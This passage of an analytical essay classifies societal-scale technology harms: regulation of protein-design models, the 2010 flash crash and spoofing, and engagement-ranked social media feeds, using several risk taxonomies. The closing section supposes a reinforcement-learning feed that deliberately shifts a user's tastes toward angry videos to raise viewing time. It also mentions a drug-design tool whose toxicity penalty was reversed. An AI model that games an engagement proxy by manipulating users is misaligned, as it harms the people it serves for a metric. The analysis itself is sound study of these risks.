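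Wentworth answers with a story about an airplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land. The mistakes stopped after somebody attached a small rubber wheel to one lever, which suggests that the design was at fault rather than the pilots. An AI system that leaves users to discover the dangerous question themselves has the same kind of fault, on a much larger scale.

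The commenter accepts much of this but doubts that disaster is inevitable, because accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology. The rate of decline matters a lot. If the chance of a disaster is 10% in the first decade and stays there, the chance of at least one in 30 decades is about 96%, but if it halves every decade, the chance of one ever happening is only about 19%.

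This reply is strong for ordinary technology but weaker for garage warheads. People have reduced accident rates largely by studying accidents, and the first few accidents with these warheads could be enormous. People also couldn't fix the problem by redesigning the generator, as engineers did with the lever, because everyone would still have the old plans.

Another commenter questions whether a text predictor could produce the design at all. If it did, it would be about as careful as the people whose writing it imitates, and possibly less so. Suppose 99% of the people who could invent such a generator would notice the danger and stay quiet, while the remaining 1% would publish. A model that imitates published articles would then imitate the inventors who hadn't noticed the danger.

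Someone else classifies the story as misuse in a world where dangerous technology is easy to get, and recommends keeping the model's weights private and controlling what it can do. These measures would help against the drug-design attacker, but much less in the fusion story, where the user means well and would probably pass any background check. A practical objection is that getting a design is only one obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, and getting the materials is another. This objection also applies to the 40,000 molecules.

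The most interesting proposal is "consent-based helpfulness", in which the system would hand over a design only once it was confident that the user wanted it and understood its implications. GPT-N would therefore keep talking to the user until the consequences for society were clear. An alternative is an agent that infers that the user wouldn't want a way to generate power in a garage if it also let people build warheads in one. The commenter who describes both prefers the first, because the second kind of agent might learn the wrong values or manipulate the user.

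Either way, the system needs a model of what people want or understand, which makes it very different from a program that scores brackets. A simpler option is to build a specific check into a narrow tool. The drug-design program had such a check, a penalty for predicted toxicity. It protected patients from a danger that a chemist might have overlooked, much as Wentworth would like. Urbina and colleagues reversed that penalty, so the program rewarded predicted toxicity instead.

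### Rules for specialized design models

Most laws about advanced AI cover models based on their generality, the amount of computation used in training, or both. Specialized design models tend to fail to meet at least one of these criteria.

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These developers must assess and reduce biological risks, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains. But the law can treat a model as a systemic risk only if the model qualifies as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

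Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, applies this to ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. The largest took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the threshold, but it writes protein sequences instead of sentences. Hopkins suggests that regulators could accept protein sequences as a language. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, think the guidelines leave little room for this. The Commission justifies the language test on the grounds that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It lists models for chess, weather patterns and physical systems among those that don't qualify.

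Qureshi and colleagues add, probably mistakenly, that even the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, exceeds the computation threshold of 10^23 operations. They report that it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion units of data. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit, training would have taken about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. If so, this version would not meet the Commission's test even if proteins counted as a language.

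Under the guidelines, a model that fails the test can, in exceptional cases, still count as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can then designate it as a systemic risk, even if its training took fewer than the 10^25 operations that would make this automatic. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission use this power for ESM3 and revise the guidelines. In May 2026 they concluded that the Act did not meaningfully regulate the model. A program that only proposes drug molecules would be even harder to classify as general-purpose.

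American thresholds are higher. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold for "frontier" models at 10^26 operations, as does a draft federal law. The largest ESM3 model used about a hundredth of that in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

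Maldonado considers training computation a poor proxy even for general-purpose models, because developers can transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one and newer models do a lot of their computing while they answer. The problem is more basic with a narrow model. The drug-design program was dangerous because of what it was scoring, which a computation threshold doesn't measure. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends a federal framework with thresholds for biological capability as well as computation. Somebody would then have to decide which capabilities matter and test for them. According to Bettelheim and Owens, a group of researchers warned earlier in 2026 that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

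Other rules apply later, when someone tries to make what a model has designed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy on synthetic DNA that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Recipients of federal money for life sciences must buy DNA only from suppliers that check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

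Screening works the same way whether a design came from a narrow tool, a chatbot or a person. It could also stop a well-meaning user who hadn't realized that a sequence was dangerous. But many screening systems look for similarity to known threats, and AI can design sequences that do the same thing without looking similar. A separate US policy from July 2026 on high-risk biological research has moved from a limited list of pathogens to an approach centered on the research's potential consequences, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

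Neither DNA screening nor that research policy is designed for the drug-design case, where the product would be an ordinary chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, bans toxic chemicals intended as weapons, regardless of how they were devised. It therefore applies to the attacker but sets no requirements for the design of the software.

Some experts in Bettelheim and Owens's article would like biology to rely on specialized tools that don't act like agents, because autonomy adds uncertainty. Such tools are getting harder to separate from agents, since general-purpose agents can already choose and operate some specialized biological tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body. A law that covers the agent could therefore prevent some misuse of the tool, but it would not affect an expert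 who runs the tool directly.

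## The 2010 flash crash

Unlike the drug-design program, which was a single tool with one owner, the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 involved thousands of traders and programs. That afternoon, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value within minutes and then recovered most of it in less than half an hour. People still disagree about which traders or programs caused the crash.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), two American regulators, investigated the crash together. They released their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later published *The Flash Crash* (2017), a study of every trade in the market where the crash began. The two accounts aren't independent, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the study.

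### A large order in a thin market

The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. Investors who own stocks can sell E-minis to protect against a fall in prices. In *Crash Cart*, the CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that markets had been "skittish all day", largely because of bad economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

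At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators didn't name the company, but according to CNNMoney (2010), press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

Trading volume served as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded each minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, roughly five times as fast.

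Volume is a bad proxy when traders keep reselling the same contracts. Suppose ten firms pass 1,000 contracts around until each firm has sold them once. The volume is 10,000, so the program sells another 900, although nobody has agreed to hold anything for more than a few seconds. On May 6, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, similarly passed contracts back and forth so quickly that researchers compared it to a game of hot potato.

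By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by about 2:55 it had returned to its pre-crash level.

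Some individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini turned. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, cite the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares sold for $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 at 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40, and many of the orders came from small investors. Someone who looked only at the day's opening and closing prices would have noticed nothing strange.

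### Programs that did their own jobs

Most of the programs involved seem to have worked roughly as their owners intended:

- The sell program kept to its 9% target. Nobody had told it to stop if the price collapsed.
- High-frequency traders kept their holdings small, as they did every day. The 16 accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues put in this group never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Just before the halt, they quickly sold about 2,000 that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.
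- Arbitrage traders, who profit from differences between markets, bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching stocks. This spread the fall to the stock market.
- Stop-loss orders sold shares automatically once their prices had dropped past a set level.

During the fall, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The traders who normally buy such a surplus and hold it for a few minutes had never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so other short-term traders bought most of it. Those traders were probably selling stocks at the same time.

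Kirilenko and colleagues also checked, second by second, how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price. The pattern during the fall was almost the same as on the three days before, when there was no order of this size to absorb, whereas the pattern for slower market makers changed. The comparison is only a correlation, and the data left out orders that never led to a trade, but it counts against the idea that high-frequency programs malfunctioned.

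Arbitrage may have been an exception. A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, presents suggestive evidence that trading between markets partly broke down. A large seller in one market would then have had to rely on buyers in that market alone.

None of these programs needed to be an agent. The sell program was barely an optimizer, since it followed a fixed rule and didn't search for anything.

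### Sarao and the spoof orders

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao had modified a commonly used trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at once. As the price moved, the program moved the orders to keep them at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but would rarely fill them.

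Sarao ran this program for more than four hours on the day of the crash. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that the program changed its orders over 81,000 times and that only 81 contracts sold. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. In the settlement, Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders and agreed to pay more than $38 million.

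In the criminal case, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them catch other cheats. Because Sarao pleaded guilty and settled, the government never had to prove its account of the crash at trial.

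Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They examined the list of waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and found a heavy imbalance in the hour before the crash, as the government claimed. But the imbalance was far from the current price, and on the days they sampled, imbalances that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They prefer the regulators' original explanation, a nervous market and a very large order, and could reproduce it in a simulation. They admit they can't rule out a role for Sarao, because other programs may have been watching those distant orders and left the market as a result.

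The timing doesn't show whether Sarao's orders contributed to the crash. He canceled them at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall, but they could already have scared off buyers. A better argument in his favor is that, by the CFTC's own count, he used the program on more than 400 trading days between 2010 and 2015, and the crash happened on only one of them.

Waddell & Reed also defended its order, saying in FOW's trade press report *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. But the day's total is a misleading comparison because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it. The order produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

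### How the cause changes the category

Critch and Russell class the crash as Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. This works if "the technology" in the first question of their tree means the whole collection of trading programs. If it means the sell program, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected", because that program presumably had an identifiable maker who didn't expect it to have a major impact on society.

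If Sarao caused the crash but expected only to nudge prices, the harm is Type 2, as it would be for a fund manager's clumsy sale. The question about impact comes first, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash, even if his orders turned out to be necessary for it. Otherwise the crash would seem to be Type 5, criminal weaponization, because Sarao meant to cheat other traders and plausibly counts as the software's creator, having modified it.

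The Type 2 remedy, software that predicts and limits its own impact, would have suited the sell program well. A rule to pause after a 2% fall might have been enough. The Type 2 remedy would not have stopped Sarao, because his program was meant to move the price. The Type 1 remedy, a regulator who can see how programs from many firms interact, is useful under either account of the crash.

Critch and Russell give people slightly too much credit when they add that people were able to step in afterward and reverse the damage. Trading first halted automatically for five seconds, and the E-mini's price recovered through ordinary buying. Exchanges later canceled some of the oddest trades.

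Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the crash under "AI race", as a small model of a "flash war". If several countries automated their defenses, one error could set off attacks and counterattacks too quickly for anyone to intervene. The comparison is good with respect to speed, but the E-mini trades on a single exchange that can halt trading for everyone at once, and no institution has that power over two armies.

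Competition probably did not cause the crash, although traders were certainly racing for speed. High-frequency traders normally made 34% of the purchases that took up a waiting offer, but 58% of those in the last 100 contracts bought before the price rose, which suggests that they were beating slower traders to the old price. No rule required anyone to keep buying E-minis in a falling market, and a firm that held large positions through a fall would take a risk that its rivals avoided. This helps explain why the market could absorb so little selling.

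However, the large order had nothing to do with the race. A mutual fund company placed it to protect its investors, using a crude program. Heavy selling also accompanied the crashes of 1929 and 1987, long before high-frequency trading. Competition therefore created the conditions for the 2010 crash, and probably much of its speed, but did not trigger it. The remedies under "AI race" still fit fairly well. They include regulation that binds all firms at once and human oversight of important decisions, and anyone watching the sell program had 13 minutes to pause it.

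The four-source scheme classifies the crash differently under the other explanations. Sarao's spoofing is malicious use, and the fund's order resembles an organizational accident. The crash was far below the scheme's threshold for a catastrophe.

The crash resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway on a small scale. The market weakened for hours, and then an order that it might have absorbed on a calmer day made it collapse. But the crash does not fall under either of Kasirzadeh's pathways, because the market recovered within the hour.

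### Google DeepMind's test for structural risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the approach of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They group risks into four areas according to what kind of remedy would help:

- Misuse: a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
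- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will, like an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems.

Under the test for the last area, a harm is structural only if no change to a single person's behavior, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it.

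The flash crash may well fail this test, although it looks like a textbook structural harm. If the regulators are right, a price limit in one trading program would probably have prevented it. Honest trading by Sarao, who was based in London, would probably have prevented it too, if the strongest form of the government's case against him is right.

An invented example shows why the test gives this result. Suppose a market can absorb 30,000 contracts in a quarter of an hour:

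| Sales in that time | Would changing one fund's program prevent the crash? | Structural on the test? |
|---|---|---|
| One fund sells 35,000 | Yes | No |
| Two funds sell 20,000 each | Yes | No |
| Two funds sell 35,000 each | No | Yes |

The second row is a problem for the test because the harm comes from the interaction between the two funds, yet stopping either one prevents it. Neither fund would have done any damage alone. The test therefore detects harm that would still happen if one of its causes were removed, which isn't the same as harm with many causes.

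On a more generous reading, which covers flash crashes in general, the crash is structural. Even if the fund had sold more carefully on May 6, another large order might have caused the same trouble on another day when traders were nervous, and no change to a single program would rule that out. Aldrich and colleagues offer some support for this reading when they compare the market to a physical system near a critical point, where any of millions of actions might have started the fall.

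As in the accountability tree, the classification follows from the cause one accepts:

| Main cause | Accountability tree | Four-source scheme | Google DeepMind's areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many programs interacting in a fragile market | Type 1 | AI race | Structural risk |
| The fund's sell program | Type 2 | Organizational risk | Mistake |
| Sarao's spoof orders | Type 2, though he meant to cheat | Malicious use | Misuse |

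For a mistake, Shah and colleagues suggest "shields" that check whether an action is safe before a system carries it out. A price limit on the sell program would be a simple shield. For misuse, they recommend restricting access and monitoring users, and the court did ban Sarao from trading. They leave structural risks out of the paper's scope because such risks often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. They also say that their four areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, so a case that fits three of them doesn't contradict their claims.

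### Circuit breakers

The regulators' remedy didn't depend on settling what caused the crash. Within weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on "circuit breakers", which would pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far, and the first took effect in June 2010. A rule called "limit up/limit down" replaced them from 2013. Under the proposal described in FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a stock that moves by a set percentage within five minutes enters a "limit state", in which it can trade only within a certain range of prices. Trading returns to normal once someone is willing to buy or sell inside the range, so a halt isn't always necessary.

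A rule like this would have stopped Accenture's shares from selling for a cent, whether the cause was a careless fund, a criminal or the speed of everyone's software. But it does not help a market absorb a large order, and it covers only the markets that adopt it. US Treasury bonds had a flash event in October 2014 and the British pound had one in October 2016, both outside the stock market.

Anyone who read the rule of the 2010 sell program could see that it ignored the price. A trading program that has learned its strategy from data may contain no such rule, and programs trained on similar data might all stop buying at the same moment. Investigators would also need access to the software. Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts of the 2010 crash never had the specifications of the other programs trading that afternoon.

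## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

A social media feed has a known owner, and any harm it does probably takes months or years, whereas the trading programs of 2010 did their damage in minutes and people still argue about which of them was to blame. Critics mostly accuse feeds of making people more hostile toward political opponents and of keeping children on their phones for longer than is good for them. Researchers have tested the first accusation with experiments, and American juries have recently heard cases about the second.

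### From predictions to a ranked feed

An engagement-based feed works roughly like this:

1. The program gathers posts that it could show a particular user.
2. For each post, it predicts what this user will do, such as click, reply or keep watching.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and puts the highest at the top.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

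The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a click is worth 10 points and each minute of viewing is worth 1 point. The company first values a reply at 10 points and later raises this to 30:

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected viewing time | Score, reply worth 10 | Score, reply worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 30% | 2% | 0.2 minutes | 3.4 | 3.8 |
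| Recipe video | 20% | 1% | 1 minute | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Political insult | 10% | 10% | 0.5 minutes | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The insult moves from last to first, although the predictions are the same and nobody designed the program to favor insults. If the company had instead left the weight on replies at 10 and raised the weight on viewing time to 3, the recipe would have ranked first.

Engagement is a proxy for what users value, but people can engage with things they don't value. Someone may reply to an insult because it is infuriating and wish they had never seen it. Companies also use A/B tests to find the ranking that keeps people coming back, so even a bad set of weights can stay in use for commercial reasons.

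### What the experiments found

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings in both sets followed bell curves with the same spread, a random ranked tweet would be angrier than a random recent one about 63% of the time. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations, and did not prefer the ranked political tweets.

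The comparison with followed accounts is important because people choose much of what they see. Studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many writers had earlier blamed YouTube's recommendations. The Twitter audit accounts for such choices better than most studies do, but it measured reactions to one tweet at a time, and a bad mood after reading a tweet may pass within hours.

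In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. After a three-day baseline, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

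Of the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than their control group. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to three years or more of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Two degrees out of 100 is still a small change, and the margin of error for the first result, 0.15 to 4.06, reached almost to zero.

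The experiment tested hostile posts rather than X's own ranking. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, but political posts overall got more than non-political ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes political posts.

Other experiments are evidence against large effects. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. They also varied how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. Science and Nature published the results in 2023. According to Piccardi and colleagues, neither change detectably affected polarization or political attitudes.

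According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the earlier studies couldn't determine whether the algorithm had already had its effect before they began. Their results therefore don't necessarily mean that feeds are harmless. To address this problem, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, looked at what happens when people switch the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks.

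Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues found them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, this is because users kept following accounts they had added while the algorithm was on.

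The study found no effect on which party people identified with. A move to the right is not a harm in itself, and it may have had as much to do with X in 2023 as with engagement ranking in general. But the result shows that a feed can change political opinions in seven weeks, which the Meta studies had given some reason to doubt. Small average effects could add up to societal-scale harm on platforms this large, but none of these experiments shows lasting damage to a society.

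### The trials over addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in how they designed or ran their platforms, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life. YouTube produced data showing that she watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that social media had caused them.

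The jury awarded $6 million in all. In June the judge refused a new trial, and by July both companies had appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

This verdict is weaker evidence about ranking than it might seem. A ranker only chooses content, and the jurors had to disregard the content of everything Kaley saw because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Instagram's design had harmed her "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Making a feed endless needs no AI, so a taxonomy of AI risk may cover only part of what went wrong here.

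A larger case ended in August. Meta settled with 47 states about a week into a federal trial, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), lists its main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
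- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no visible counts of likes
- the option of a feed that isn't personalized

The last of these does concern ranking. Meta will also pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, gives the company's 2025 revenue as $201 billion. The payments would average less than 1% of that revenue per year, and the design changes may well matter more.

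Other cases continue. Jury selection in a second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on October 28. Meta settled two days later, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

### When the company finds out

On the accountability tree, Meta is a unified creator, and it presumably expects a feed built for much of the world to have a major impact. As with the email helper, the harm is Type 3 (worse than expected). It becomes Type 4 (willful indifference) if the company sees a substantial risk and continues anyway.

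It is hard to say when this happened at Meta. The states alleged that the company had kept minors hooked even though its own researchers had made it aware of the harm (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The Wall Street Journal began publishing reports about the company in 2021. According to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), an investigation the states joined that November found that Meta had documented mental-health harms internally. But that is one side's account, and the settlement ended the trial before the judge could rule on it.

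According to MLex, the Los Angeles jury found that the companies "knew or should reasonably have known" that their apps were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them. Either is enough for a court, but in the tree, a company that should have known but didn't belongs under Type 3, while one that knew belongs under Type 4.

Two other details suggest Type 4. The jury also found "malice, oppression or fraud", and *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, by the law firm Crowell, describes internal documents in which executives discussed their products' addictive effects on children. The article adds that the jury was not unanimous.

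The classification of a case like Kaley's depends on when Meta recognized the risk. She was 20 in early 2026, so she must have joined Instagram around 2015. If Meta first recognized the risk in 2021, her first six years on the app fall under Type 3 and the rest under Type 4, even though she was using the same app throughout. If the company's researchers had raised the alarm earlier, Type 4 would start earlier too.

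The change of type leads to a sensible change of remedy. For Type 3, Critch and Russell want developers to check directly whether people benefit. Milli and colleagues tried something similar when they re-ranked the tweets they had collected, using what users said they wanted to see. The re-ranked feed was less angry, partisan and hostile, though it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

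Asking users would be less useful when a company already knows the answer and profits from ignoring it. Critch and Russell observe that worried employees may find it very hard to change a profitable strategy without some chance of outside exposure or intervention. The settlement provides for both by appointing an independent auditor with wide access to Meta's information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. This is close to the regular outside examination that Critch and Russell recommend for Type 4.

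The tree covers risks to society, however, and a company could know that a feature harms some teenagers without expecting it to harm society. Kaley's injuries alone would be far below the tree's threshold. Thousands of people have filed similar lawsuits, which makes the larger claim more plausible but doesn't establish it. Both companies also pointed to safety tools they already offered. If those tools were a serious attempt to fix the problem, "willful indifference" is the wrong description, as it was for the drug-design company that published a warning. The description fits if the companies knew that few teenagers used the tools.

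### Three sources for one feed

Hendrycks and colleagues use social media feeds as an example of proxy gaming, which they put under rogue AIs. But the feeds also match hazards elsewhere in the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues list companies that put profits before safety under AI race, and organizations that suppress internal concerns under organizational risks. Each source explains something different about the case:

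| Source | What it would explain | Evidence | Matching remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI race | Why no company limits use on its own | Meta's limits get stricter if rivals accept similar ones | Rules that bind every platform |
| Organizational risks | Why internal warnings changed so little | The states' claims about Meta's research | Independent audits |
| Rogue AIs (proxy gaming) | Why feeds select political posts that users don't prefer | Milli and colleagues' audit | A better measure of what users value |

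The settlement gives unusually concrete evidence of competition. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, and the nighttime block grows from six hours to nine. The stricter limits would last ten years, twice as long as the two-hour limit. A platform that limited teenagers to an hour a day and blocked them at night would presumably lose many of them to rivals that did not. However, the terms reflect the parties' concerns in 2026 and don't show why Meta built its feed as it did.

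Whether the triple placement is a flaw depends partly on whether the two accusations against feeds count as one case. They seem to have different causes. A time limit directly reduces how much people use a platform, so competition plausibly explains why no company wanted to be the first to adopt one. Competition is a much weaker explanation for the hostile posts. When Piccardi and colleagues moved those posts down the feed, they found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they posted, shared or liked things. A company could apparently have done the same without losing much engagement, so a poor proxy or an inattentive organization is a better explanation. However, the experiment lasted only a week and could have missed a small loss of engagement.

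Treating "the feed" as two cases removes some of the overlap, but not all of it. Compulsive use by teenagers could still involve both competition and ignored warnings. The remaining overlap seems to reflect several causes, not a defect in the categories, since a company can face common rules and an outside audit at the same time.

The scheme is less helpful for deciding which remedy should come first. If one platform began ranking by what users say they value, its users might spend more of their time on platforms that didn't. Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one. A better proxy may therefore last only if rules also cover competing platforms.

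The word "rogue" fits these feeds no better than it fit the hospital tool. Meta was able to promise teenagers a feed without personalization, so it had not lost control of the ranking. The jury's finding of "malice" does not put the case under malicious use either. Huamani and Ortutay explain the legal term as "highly egregious conduct", whereas by malicious use Hendrycks and colleagues mean people using AI in order to cause devastation.

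### What would show that the harm builds up

On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, what matters is whether harm outpaces recovery. For feeds, this depends heavily on how quickly the effects wear off.

Suppose a more hostile feed makes a person 2 degrees colder toward the other party each week. If none of the effect wore off, someone who started at 50 degrees would reach zero in 25 weeks, which is hard to believe. If half of the accumulated drop faded every week, the drop would level off at 4 degrees. If only a tenth faded, it would level off at 20. A one-week experiment would give about the same result in all three cases.

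Piccardi and colleagues found some evidence that the effects fade. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when asked inside the feed, but surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The change in feelings about the other party was still there the day after the experiment ended, but nobody measured it a month later.

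Experiments that switch an algorithm off may fail to distinguish a feed that has done no harm from one that has done lasting harm, because in either case the switch may change nothing, at least for a while. The Meta studies are therefore compatible with both the most reassuring account and one of the most worrying. Gauthier and colleagues' results on switching the algorithm on favor lasting effects, which could plausibly persist through the accounts that people keep following.

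Researchers could get better evidence by assigning people to different feeds when they first join a platform and following them for several years. If the harm accumulates, the gap between the groups should keep growing and should remain after everyone gets the same feed. For Kasirzadeh's purposes, researchers would also need to show that persistent anger makes a society worse at correcting its problems, for example because fewer people accept court rulings or election results.

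The settlement may supply some data on teenagers. The auditor and the states will regularly assess whether Meta has introduced the new features and whether they work. If the effects of heavy use wear off quickly, teenagers should do better soon after the limits begin. If the effects build up, teenagers who have already had years of heavy use should improve less than those who join later. The comparison will be messy because the limits apply to all of Meta's teenage users, and older teenagers differ from younger ones in many other ways.

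### Feeds that learn to change what people want

The feed described so far predicts what a user will do with each post. A feed trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for outcomes over weeks or months, could instead learn to choose posts that lead to those outcomes.

A hypothetical user would watch documentaries for 10 minutes every day. They would watch angry videos for only 8 minutes on the first day, but each day of angry videos would add a minute to the next day's viewing, up to a maximum of 20 minutes a day. A ranker that maximizes today's viewing will choose documentaries every day and get 300 minutes over 30 days. A system that learns from the monthly total can choose angry videos instead and get 522 minutes. It loses three minutes over the first two days, but from the fourth day on it gets more viewing than documentaries would, because the user's tastes have changed.

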